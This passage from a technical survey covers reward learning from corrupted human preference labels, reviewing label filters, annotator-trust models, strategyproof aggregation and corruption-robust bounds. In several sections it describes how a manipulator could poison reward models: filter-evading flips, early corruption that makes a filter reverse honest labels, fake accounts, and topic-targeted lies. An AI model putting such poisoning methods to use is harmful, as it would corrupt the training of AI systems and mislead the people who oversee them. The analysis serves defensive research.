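Over six tasks and four flip rates, SARA scored higher in 16 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 5.5 points. Its advantage is steadiness more than peak performance, and on Hopper recordings that included expert behaviour, it scored 80 with clean labels, compared with 90 for the Preference Transformer. Grouping the segments appears to matter, because when Rajaram and colleagues applied the same kind of training to individual segments and then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the score on the first Hopper task with 10% flips fell from 83.7 to 65.2.

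SARA doesn't yet handle labels that arrive during training, so it can't be added to PEBBLE without changes. The experiments also used only random label flips. An adversary could instead aim all the flips at one kind of bad behaviour, which would then form a consistent group within the preferred set.

### Errors that do not stand out

RIME and TREND both assume that false labels have a higher loss than correct ones. In RIME's formula, ρ is the upper bound on the loss of correct labels. The losses of correct and flipped labels are certain not to overlap only if ρ is below ln 2 (about 0.69), which means that the model already ranks every pair correctly. When the model ranks a pair wrongly, the correct label has the higher loss. When it scores the two responses almost equally, both labels have a loss near 0.69, and the filter can barely distinguish them.

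Real errors often fall on such pairs. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, criticise existing filters for assuming that errors are equally likely everywhere, when difficult prompts cause more of them. They ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for probable labelling errors, on several public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the examples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in Stanford Human Preferences. The last figure is probably too high as an estimate of real errors, because Cleanlab relies on a classifier's predictions, much as the filters do, and may count difficult or disputed cases as errors.

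Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the assumption directly. They made the chance of a flip depend on the segments:

| Noise type | Pairs most likely to receive a false label |
|---|---|
| Distance | Segments with similar states and actions |
| VAE | Segments that look similar to a neural network trained to compress them |
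| Magnitude | Segments with very different joint torques |
| Margin | Segments to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores |
| Hybrid | Segments that rank high on a mix of the margin measure and one of the others |

The experiments compared RIME with PEBBLE and two of its successors, SURF and RUNE, none of which filters labels, using five runs per setting. RIME generally performed better with random flips than with margin or hybrid noise. It often did better still with magnitude noise, perhaps because errors that follow such a simple rule are easy to recognise. The table gives returns on HalfCheetah, with RIME's first and PEBBLE's second.

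| Noise type | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 652 / 635 | 555 / 584 | 473 / 466 | 309 / 234 |
| Distance | 585 / 435 | 568 / 539 | 381 / 399 | 270 / 231 |
| Magnitude | 642 / 600 | 594 / 534 | 440 / 307 | 114 / 135 |
| Margin | 550 / 673 | 455 / 488 | 182 / 322 | 2 / 188 |
| Hybrid of distance and margin | 562 / 672 | 508 / 634 | 295 / 514 | 0 / 280 |

Under the last two types, PEBBLE beat RIME at every error rate, and at 40% RIME learned essentially nothing. However, HalfCheetah is an unfavourable task for RIME, since its filter had little advantage there even under random flips.

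A filter can do serious harm on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that it usually does. Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can beat RIME in most settings. They report that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But this count compares RIME with whichever of the other three did best in each case, and a developer has to choose one method in advance. Against PEBBLE alone, and excluding random flips, RIME had the lower average return in 18 of 28 settings on HalfCheetah, 8 of 28 on Walker and 4 of 28 on Quadruped. On three robot-arm tasks, it had the lower return in 9 of 48 settings, seven of them on Hammer.

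Even many errors can be fairly harmless if they fall on similar segments. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, to label a pole-balancing task, and 46% of its labels were wrong, mostly on images that looked alike. The agent still learned, with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random.

If developers know which kind of pair tends to be mislabeled, they can drop those pairs. Li and colleagues tried this on Walker with distance noise. It consistently beat plain RIME when they also knew the error rate, but a developer under attack knows neither the error rate nor which kind of pair tends to be mislabeled.

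### Flips designed to pass the filter

Li and colleagues also simulated an adversary who knows the true ranking and RIME's filter. This adversary flips the labels whose false versions diverge least from the model's predictions, because those are the most likely to pass the filter. This attack did more damage than random flips on all three robot-arm tasks and at all four error rates. In the task of sweeping a ball into a hole, with 20% of labels flipped, RIME's return was 346 under this attack and 1,331 under random flips.

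On Walker, the attack did less damage than random flips at every error rate, possibly because the flips most likely to pass the filter are on close pairs and pairs the model already ranks wrongly, where a false label changes less. An adversary who aims only to evade the filter may therefore waste part of the corruption budget.

### Turning the filter against honest labels

Like Hölder-DPO, a filter can wrongly flag honest labels once early false ones have shaped the reward model. RIME cannot filter labels in the first session because ρ, and therefore its filtering threshold, starts at infinity.

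Suppose the manipulator supplies all the labels in the first three of ten sessions on Walker, 300 of 1,000 in total, and always favours standing still over walking. In the fourth session, 100 honest labels arrive that all favour walking. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each false label have a divergence of 0.05, let β be 1, and let the reward model give every honest label the same probability, p. RIME's formulas then produce three outcomes:

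- If p is above about 0.5%, RIME keeps the honest labels, and the reward model begins to recover.
- If p is between 0.1% and 0.5%, RIME ignores them.
- If p is below 0.1%, RIME reverses them, and the honest annotators' work strengthens the false ranking.

A large group of badly fitting labels makes RIME more tolerant, because it increases the standard deviation s, which raises the threshold. But the reward model can still easily become confident enough for RIME to reverse a label. The model's reward for each step lies between −1 and 1, and a segment has 50 steps, so an average difference of only about 0.14 per step produces a margin of 6.9, at which the model gives the label a probability of 0.1%.

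TREND's selection rule has no such tolerance. If it kept the 60% of these 400 labels with the lowest loss, all 240 labels it kept could be false. Having the three models exchange selections would not help much, because they all learned from the same early labels. The demonstrations would still guide the policy correctly.

*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (2021) describes the same danger for a classifier that selects which examples people label. Early corruption can make the classifier confident in a wrong conclusion. It then selects examples based on that conclusion and may never recover, even after the corruption stops.

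No published experiment appears to corrupt only the early labels and then count how many honest labels a filter rejects or reverses. Li and colleagues' study comes closest, but its adversary flips labels throughout training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies attackers who adapt while a model learns, but its reward-learning experiment trains a simple linear model on helpfulness scores and has no agent whose behaviour determines the next comparisons.

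RIME and TREND also ignore who supplied each label. In the Walker example, the 300 false labels might all come from a few accounts. A method that estimated trust for each annotator, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) does, could use that pattern to expose the attack.

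## Learning which annotators to trust, ignore or reverse

If the developer knows who gave each label, they can judge it by that person's other answers. An annotator who clicks at random agrees with the others about half the time, and their labels are useless. If an annotator contradicts the others on nearly every pair, they have misread the instructions or are lying, but the developer can still use those labels by reversing them.

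### Crowd-ranking models

This idea comes from research on ranking items with crowdsourced comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each annotator k a number η_k, the probability that the annotator reports the true preference. Their model, Crowd-BT, predicts that annotator k prefers A to B with probability

η_k σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_B − r_A).

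At η_k = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model. At 0.5 the prediction is 50% whatever the scores, so a random clicker's labels have no effect on the ranking. At 0 the two items' predicted probabilities swap, so fitting the model reverses that annotator's labels.

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead multiplies the score difference by an accuracy γ_k, which is negative for an adversary, so annotator k prefers A to B with probability σ(γ_k (r_A − r_B)). The two models make different predictions for clear-cut pairs. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with η = 0.8 picks the better item 74% of the time at a score difference of 2.20, and never more than 80% of the time. In Jin and colleagues' model, an annotator with γ = 0.5 does so 75% of the time at 2.20 and 92% at a difference of 5. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who make mistakes at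 a fixed rate, while Jin and colleagues' model suits those who have trouble seeing small differences.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues compared several such models on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. On the original data, the best model put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0% for plain Bradley–Terry. Modelling the workers may have helped so little because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. The team then added simulated workers who clicked at random, favoured one side of the screen or reversed their answers, and who made up as much as 44% of the total. Plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate, and the models with a signed accuracy did best.

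All of these models score a fixed list of items, but the reward model in the PEBBLE loop must also score behaviour that nobody has compared.

### A signed trust value in the reward model

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* adds a signed accuracy to PEBBLE, in a method called TriTrust-PBRL. All annotators share one reward model, and each annotator k has a trust value α_k. The loss for one of that annotator's labels becomes −log σ(α_k m), where m is the margin, and the label's pull on the margin becomes

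α_k (1 − σ(α_k m)).

A label from an annotator with a trust of 1 updates the reward model as in ordinary training, while a label from an annotator with a trust of 0 has no effect. If the trust is −1, a flipped label updates the model exactly as the correct label would have.

Training also adjusts the trust values. Each label pushes α_k by m(1 − σ(α_k m)), so trust rises when the annotator prefers the segment that the reward model scores higher, and falls otherwise. If the scores of two segments differ by d and the annotator picks the higher-scored one with probability p, the average push is d(p − σ(α_k d)), which is zero when σ(α_k d) = p. The table uses d = 2.20.

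| Annotator | Picks the higher-scored segment | Push when trust is 0 | Trust where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | +0.88 | 1 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 10% | −0.88 | −1 |

If a random annotator's trust drifts up to 1, the average push becomes −0.88 and brings trust back down. This calculation assumes the reward model is fixed. In training, the reward model changes at every step and the batches are small, so trust may not settle exactly at these values.

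Every trust value starts at 0.01, which on its own would leave the labels with almost no pull on the reward model. Later, the trust of a consistent annotator could grow without limit, and a few badly predicted labels would dominate. The method therefore uses a normalised trust,

tanh(α_k) / max_j |tanh(α_j)|,

which always gives at least one annotator a trust of 1 or −1. At the start all the values are equal, so everyone has a normalised trust of 1 and the first update is ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

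Normalisation alone suppresses random annotators too slowly, so the method also weights each annotator's labels in proportion to |tanh(α_k)|. The influence of an annotator with one-eighth of the maximum trust is then scaled to one-sixty-fourth of the most trusted annotator's, instead of one-eighth. A consistent adversary keeps full weight because the weight does not depend on the sign of α_k.

The last change separates the reward model's update from the trust update, though both happen in the same step. The reward model's update treats the trust values and weights as constants, while the trust update treats the margins as constants and leaves out the weights. Without this separation, training could reduce the loss just by lowering the weight of annotators whose labels the reward model predicts badly.

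The team tested these parts on Walker with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one adversary. The full method held a return of about 950. Without the weights, the return levelled off near 550. A version that used Crowd-BT's formula instead of signed trust learned more slowly, reached about 850 and fell to roughly 700 near the end.

### Why the majority decides the sign

The predictions depend only on trust multiplied by the difference in reward, so changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted probability of every label the same. Three reliable annotators and one adversary therefore produce two equally good fits. In one, the reward is correct and the trust values are 1, 1, 1 and −1. In the other, the reward is reversed and the trust values are −1, −1, −1 and 1. An agent trained on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what the reliable annotators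 want, and more labels of the same kind would not reveal the error.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* proves that, if the annotators' pairs overlap enough, this sign is the only ambiguity left after normalisation, apart from a constant shift in the reward that changes no comparison. The theorem does not apply to the robot experiments, because each annotator labelled different pairs and only the shared reward model connected their labels.

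The data do not determine the sign, so it depends on where training starts. If the reward model starts at zero everywhere, all margins are zero and the trust values initially have zero gradient. Every label affects the reward model equally strongly, so the more numerous side sets its direction. Once the reward model has a rough ranking, trust rises for annotators who agree with it and falls for the others, which reinforces the ranking. If the reward model instead starts with large random scores, it already has a ranking before it is trained on any labels, and trust rises for the annotators who happen to agree with that ranking.

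The team tested this without an agent, using 500 artificial trajectories with a known true reward. Each annotator labelled 256 pairs that no one else saw. The table shows the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

| Annotators | Reward starts at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
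| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The starting scores do not have to be exactly zero. When they were random and about as large as those an ordinary neural network produces, every group in which reliable annotators outnumbered adversaries still succeeded in at least 92% of runs.

The experiments covered all 66 combinations of reliable, random and adversarial annotators in a group of ten. With the zero start, the method found the correct reward in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered adversaries, did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal, and usually found the reversed reward when adversaries outnumbered reliable annotators. Random annotators had little effect, although many of them could make the results less clear-cut when the other two groups were close in size. The method therefore needs more reliable annotators than adversaries, but the reliable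 ones can be far fewer than half of all annotators.

Learning how much to trust each annotator makes this threshold matter more. Suppose honest annotators prefer the better of two items 90% of the time. With three reliable annotators and one adversary, the better item wins 70% of comparisons, and ordinary training gives a reward margin of 0.85. Correct trust values restore the margin to 2.20, the value that honest annotators alone would give. With one reliable annotator and three adversaries, ordinary training gives −0.85, while trust learning gives −2.20 because it trusts the adversaries and reverses the honest annotator's labels.

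The crowd-ranking models also assume that most annotators are trustworthy. Jin and colleagues point out the sign problem and start every annotator's accuracy at 1. Chen and colleagues also begin by trusting everyone, and fit the item scores before they adjust any annotator's η.

### Adversaries who lie only sometimes

The adversary in these tests always reversed the true preference, which makes the pattern easy to learn. The team also tried three reliable annotators with a fourth who acted as an adversary on a random 25% or 50% of pairs. With the zero start, the method found the correct reward in every run. At 50%, its trust in the fourth annotator settled near zero, so it ignored that annotator's labels. At 25%, trust settled slightly above zero, so the false labels still had some influence in the wrong direction.

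A manipulator with a specific target can lie only about that target. Suppose an annotator answers honestly on 95% of pairs and reverses the 5% that concern one topic. At a score difference of 2.20, this annotator still picks the higher-scored item 86% of the time, and training stops lowering the annotator's trust value at 0.83. The false labels on the chosen topic then count almost as much as honest ones. Wu and colleagues' attack on a language-model dataset needed an even smaller share of flipped labels, so a single trust value per annotator offers little protection against it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* leaves context-dependent trust to future work.

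### Results in the PEBBLE loop

On three control tasks, the team compared TriTrust-PBRL with PEBBLE, RIME (the label filter) and MCP, a method that mixes labelled comparisons to reduce the effect of corrupted ones. Four scripted teachers labelled separate pairs, and one always reversed the true preference. Each result is the average of ten runs.

On Sweep Into, a robot-arm task, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On Cheetah, TriTrust-PBRL's return was about 800, and the others' were at most 570. On Door Open, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's dropped sharply. When a random annotator replaced the adversary, the gaps on Sweep Into and Cheetah narrowed.

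These gains show that annotator identities are valuable, but not that signed trust is the best way to use them, because none of the other three methods uses identities. The closest test of another identity-based method is the Crowd-BT version on Walker.

The experiments on the fourth task, Walker, varied the amount of feedback from 500 to 5,000 labels, with five annotators. A consistent adversary was often more useful than a random annotator. With 500 labels, two reliable and three random annotators produced a return of 263, and replacing one random annotator with an adversary raised it to 533. Across the four available comparisons of this kind, the average gain was 98 at 500 labels and had disappeared by 3,000. Where adversaries dominated, extra labels did not improve returns as they did in the other groups.

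### Fake accounts

The majority condition applies to accounts rather than people, and one person can open several accounts. Chen and colleagues mentioned robots that pose as human annotators to collect payment. A manipulator with seven accounts could outnumber six honest annotators and reverse both the reward model and the trust placed in all six.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) considers an adversary who controls all the malicious voters, sees the honest votes and knows the ranking algorithm. It proves that once malicious voters make up half of the total, no algorithm using only the votes can produce a good ranking for every possible set of true scores with probability above one half. If half the voters follow one set of scores and half follow another, the votes look the same whichever half is honest.

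Datar and colleagues' algorithm works when fewer than half of the voters are malicious, even if those voters do not simply reverse the correct answers. It has the same voters compare one item with the same set of others, then removes voters whose combined answers are far from the median. This requires many labels on each pair, whereas TriTrust-PBRL does not.

A manipulator may not need the most accounts. At the zero start, every label has the same influence on the sign, so an account that supplies twice as many labels has twice the influence. Likewise, a manipulator who supplies most of the labels in the first session could set the sign before most honest annotators arrive. The synthetic tests gave every annotator the same number of labels from the outset, so they covered neither case. Limiting the labels per account would help against a fast labeller, but would also encourage the manipulator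 to open more accounts.

Many small accounts create a further problem, because it is hard to judge an annotator from a handful of labels. In a simulation, Shejole and colleagues kept the total at 25,000 comparisons and increased the number of workers from 500 to 8,000, which cut the average from 50 comparisons per worker to about three. Every method became less accurate as the number of workers grew.

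Evidence from outside the crowd can show whether to trust or reverse an annotator's labels without relying on an honest majority. If bad annotators may dominate, Chen and colleagues suggest setting each annotator's starting η from their accuracy on a few gold pairs, for which experts have supplied the correct answer. They also suggest treating a pair as gold without expert review if more than ten annotators have labelled it and at least 90% of them agree. This is unsafe against fake accounts, because one person with eleven accounts could create a false gold pair. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which studies labels from unvetted users of language models, instead uses performance gaps between models as a signal of label quality.

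### Annotators with preferences of their own

Signed trust assumes that all annotators judge by the same true reward. An annotator who honestly wants something else looks the same as an adversary, so the method may reverse that person's labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* warns that this could override legitimate minority views.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

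Annotators who want different things may have a reason to lie even if they don't want to damage the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to bring the final policy closer to their own taste. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across all annotators.

In a version of one of their examples, Cara values only detail in an answer and Dan values only warmth. Answer A contains 0.5 units of each, and answer B contains 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. Cara labels as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, which lowers her reported value for A from 0.5 to 0.

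| Answer | Cara's true value | Dan's true value | True total | Total after Cara's false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Cara and Dan are both honest, the developer chooses A. Cara's lie changes the choice to B, which raises her value from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves Dan with a value of 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that annotators can manipulate a method that maximises the value of the worst-off annotator in the same way.

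One such annotator can ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose an answer has a lot of a feature nobody cares about, a little of something Cara likes, and nothing the others want. If Cara pretends to care intensely about the irrelevant feature, the developer chooses that answer, even though she gains almost nothing from it and the others lose nearly everything they could have had.

Ordinary reward modelling creates a similar incentive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when annotators differ in ways the model cannot see, training implicitly combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. An annotator can therefore help a favourite response by voting against its closest rival, even in comparisons where the rival is better.

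### What a strategyproof method gives up

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a deterministic voting rule can produce at least three outcomes and nobody can gain by lying, it must always follow one fixed voter. Suppose each of ten annotators values a different favourite answer at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99, and everything else at almost nothing. Picking the shared choice gives an average value of 0.99, but following one annotator gives only about 0.1.

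Following the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator also removes the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof method. In the ten-annotator case, random dictatorship still averages only about 0.1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming more about the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. In their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

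1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from that person's labels, with a confidence region around the estimate.
2. For every combination of weights within these regions, take the median weight of each feature across annotators.
3. Choose the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

Annotators gain nothing by exaggerating when their weights are combined by taking the median. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.26 and the median is 0.2. If the first annotator reports −100 instead of −0.3, the mean falls to about −19.7, but the median stays at 0.2.

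This argument works only if the policy can adjust each feature independently. Cara and Dan's choice breaks that assumption, because the only answer with more detail has no warmth. With d features and n labels per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is larger when the labelled pairs cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling the number of labels therefore halves the possible gain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits the gain from misreporting without eliminating it.

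The method also gives up some quality when everyone is honest. Apart from logarithmic and coverage factors, its shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The second term grows with the number of annotators, k, so if k doubles, each person must provide four times as many labels to keep the term unchanged. This term remains even if all the annotators want the same thing. The first term shrinks as annotators join only if the median weight approaches the mean, which may not happen when tastes are skewed. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, so the method avoids a feature that would raise the average value.

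The strategyproofness guarantee covers one annotator who misreports, not one person with several accounts. In the five-annotator example, the annotator whose weight is −0.3 can open two more accounts that also report negative weights. The median of the seven weights is then −0.1, so the policy now avoids the feature.

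## Guarantees when the number of corrupted labels is bounded

Calculating trust values requires knowing who gave each label. Other researchers assume only a limit on the number of corrupted labels, and prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of a good one.

### A robust reward estimate from a fixed dataset

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) considers a fixed dataset of N comparisons between trajectories, which are complete runs of H steps. An attacker may change a share ε of the comparisons, altering the recorded behaviour as well as the labels. The paper calls this Huber contamination, but its formal definition lets the attacker read the dataset before choosing what to change, so its guarantees also cover this stronger attacker.

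They assume that d known features describe each step, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features. Learning the reward then means estimating the weights, θ. Ordinary maximum likelihood fits θ to every label. Trimmed maximum likelihood instead looks for the weights and the subset of (1 − ε)N labels that fit each other best:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Keep the (1 − ε)N labels to which the current weights give the highest probability.
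3. Refit the weights to these labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood improves by less than ε².

Because the manipulator may also have changed the recorded behaviour, the method first rescales the features and filters out unusual comparisons.

Trimming closely resembles removing high-loss labels, which did little against Wu and colleagues' attack on language-model data. The guarantee for trimming comes from an added assumption about the honest data, called uniform coverage. Uniform coverage means that the compared trajectories differ enough in every direction of the feature space that the manipulator can't dominate any one direction. The theorem requires ξ, the coverage of the least covered direction, to be at least 5ε.

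The ten-pair example does not meet this condition. Suppose each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for one item and 0 for the other. Each direction then accounts for a tenth of the comparisons, so ξ is 0.1 and the theorem allows at most 2% corruption, but the attack flipped 8% of the labels. After the attack, every pair had one label that disagreed with the rest. Trimming eight labels would remove eight of those ten labels and leave the attacked pair reversed.

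### Choosing a policy pessimistically

Real datasets rarely have uniform coverage. Without it, very different weights can fit the labels almost equally well, so the single best fit may be far from the truth. Mandal and colleagues therefore build a confidence set, which contains all weights whose average log-likelihood is at most ζ below that of the best fit, where

ζ = 6εH√d + 2(d/N) log(HN/δ)

and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The second term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the first does not, because the manipulator's share of the data stays the same.

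The method then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across the weights in the set. It measures performance relative to a reference policy, because preferences reveal only differences in reward.

Suppose two reward functions remain in the set. Under the best fit, walking earns 1.0 more than standing still and jumping earns 1.5 more. Under the other, walking earns 0.8 more and jumping earns 0.5 less. An agent trained on the best fit would jump. A pessimistic agent would walk, which earns at least 0.8 more than standing still.

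Pessimism makes it harder to promote a behaviour that annotators rarely compared, because the confidence set still contains reward functions that score it badly. However, the method also avoids good behaviour that the data cover poorly, so the guarantee compares the learned policy only with policies that the data cover.

### How the error grows with the corrupted share

The error is the difference in true value between a well-covered target policy and the learned one. Its upper bound grows with the corrupted share ε at a rate that depends on the coverage. The last column shows how much the bound shrinks when ε falls from 1% to 0.01%, with everything else held constant and enough data to make sampling error negligible.

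| Coverage of the data | Growth of the error limit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: comparisons vary in every direction | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)), nearly proportional to ε | 41-fold |
| Low relative condition number: comparisons vary in the directions where the target policy differs from the reference | ε^(1/4) for small ε | 3.2-fold |
| The same, and the target policy's average features also lie in well-covered directions | √ε | 10-fold |

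The fourth root in the second row comes partly from the algorithm. Finding the least favourable weights requires knowing how the best achievable value changes with θ. The existing robust learning algorithm that the method calls returns only a policy and an estimated value, so the method estimates the slope by calling it at many nearby weights. The number of calls grows with d⁵/ε³, which is 100 billion for ten features and 1% corruption. For the third row, Mandal and colleagues designed a new algorithm that also returns the average features of the best policy, which give the slope directly and greatly reduce the number of calls.

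The formulas are more useful for comparing cases than for predicting the error in any one case. The limit for uniform coverage includes a factor of exp(2L), where L is the greatest length of a trajectory's feature vector. Under the paper's scaling, L can reach √H for a trajectory of H steps, so this factor can exceed a million when H is 50. The proofs also assume linear rewards and linear dynamics. The paper reports only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leaves language models to future work.

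### Several agents with separate preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to n agents that affect one another, such as self-driving cars. Each comparison has one label per agent, and the manipulator may again change a share ε of the comparisons.

The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The Nash gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change, so it is zero at an equilibrium. For each agent, the method subtracts a pessimistic estimate of its current reward from an optimistic estimate of its reward under its best alternative policy. If an agent's reward is between 4 and 5 now and would be between 4.5 and 5.5 after switching, the estimated gain is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. The true gap is at most the sum of these estimates,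 so policies that make the sum small also have a small true gap.

The upper bound on the Nash gap is nearly proportional to nε with uniform coverage and proportional to n√ε with weaker coverage. The weaker condition still requires data on an equilibrium and on every deviation from it by a single agent, because without data on the deviations it is impossible to tell whether an agent would gain by deviating.

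These rates match the best single-agent results except for the factor n. Earlier work showed that linear growth in ε is the best possible under uniform coverage. Nika and colleagues leave open whether weaker coverage makes the square root unavoidable or a better algorithm could remove it.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, so the first two algorithms are impractical. A third algorithm instead finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate their actions, for instance through a shared random signal. It keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

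### Bounded flips in online learning

Unlike a learner with a fixed dataset, which has to avoid what it is unsure about, an online learner can ask for more labels. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a simple version of online learning. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, chooses two actions, such as responses, and receives one preference label. An adversary sees the pair and the honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in total. Regret here counts the shortfall of both chosen actions.

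Their algorithm, RCDB, has a regret of at most

d√T/κ + dC/κ,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, and κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels, and the flips add a separate cost.

The bounds for some earlier methods for the related problem of learning from numerical rewards multiply the two terms instead of adding them, giving dC√T. With ten features, a million rounds and 1,000 flips, and ignoring κ and the constants, the sum is 20,000, or 0.02 per round. The product is ten million, or ten per round, which guarantees nothing when rewards are bounded.

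For some algorithms, better proofs can't remove the multiplication of C by √T from the regret bound. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that a standard optimistic learner that weights all labels equally can suffer regret of order C√T, up to a maximum of order T. In the example, C√T and T are both a million, so corrupting one label in a thousand can be enough to stop such a learner's average regret from falling.

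Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep regret below (d√T + dC)/κ on every problem, up to constant factors. RCDB is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors, and some regret proportional to the number of flips is unavoidable.

### How uncertainty weighting works

RCDB avoids the multiplication by giving less weight to labels on unfamiliar pairs. Let x be the difference between the two actions' feature vectors. The algorithm summarises earlier comparisons in a matrix,

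M = λI + κ(w₁x₁x₁ᵀ + w₂x₂x₂ᵀ + …),

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of earlier labels. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u = √(xᵀM⁻¹x),

which is high if few earlier pairs differed in a similar way. The new label gets the weight

w = min(1, a/u), with a = √d / (C√κ).

Without these weights, a label on an unfamiliar pair could change the estimated reward a lot, because few other labels would offset it. With them, all C flips together add only aC = √(d/κ) to the estimation error the algorithm allows for. This is no larger than the allowance for ordinary random disagreement, and it does not depend on C.

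For example, with ten features, 100 flips, λ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the constant a is 0.1. The first comparison in a new direction has an uncertainty of 1 if x has length 1, so its label gets a weight of 0.1. The weight reaches 0.5 after about 800 comparisons in that direction and 1 after about 1,800. Each early label that a manipulator flips therefore has little effect, but honest early labels also count for less, which slows learning.

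Because the weight depends on the pair and not on its label, an honest label that contradicts the current reward estimate keeps its full weight, whereas RIME's filter might ignore or reverse it. The regret bound holds whether the flips come early, late or evenly spread.

RCDB also chooses pairs optimistically, picking the two actions that maximize the sum of their estimated rewards plus a bonus proportional to u. If early flips make a good action look bad, the bonus can lead RCDB to compare that action again while its reward is still uncertain.

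The factor 1/κ can be large for Bradley–Terry preferences because the curve σ flattens as reward differences grow. If rewards lie between −B and B, 1/κ is about 9.5 for B = 1, 57 for B = 2 and 405 for B = 3. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues uses the slope at each pair instead of the smallest slope overall, which removes 1/κ from the √T term but not from the term for flips. The adversary sees each pair and can concentrate its flips on pairs with a nearly certain winner, where a flipped label also has the most influence in ordinary reward modelling.

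### When nobody knows the number of flips

RCDB's weights depend on C, the number of flipped labels. Designers who don't know C have to choose a tolerance, C̄. If C stays below C̄, the bound holds with C̄ in place of C. If C exceeds C̄, regret may grow in proportion to T, which means the learner may never improve.

Setting C̄ to √T protects against up to √T corrupted labels without changing the order of the regret. That is 1% of labels over 10,000 rounds, but only 0.1% over a million. For the 5,000 labels in Cao and colleagues' setup, √T is about 71, or 1.4% of the labels, far below the 10% error rate in most robot experiments.

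Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an algorithm that keeps improving when the number of flips grows faster than √T cannot also have near-optimal regret when no labels are corrupted. As with the bound for R3M, the bound on average regret does not shrink towards zero if a manipulator controls a fixed share of annotators.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply uncertainty weighting to tasks with several steps per episode. The learner makes one comparison per episode, always against a fixed reference. It maximises the average result over the worst share q of outcomes, which suits tasks where rare failures matter most. Over K episodes, the main terms of the regret bound are

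(d/κ)√(K/q) + dC/(κq).

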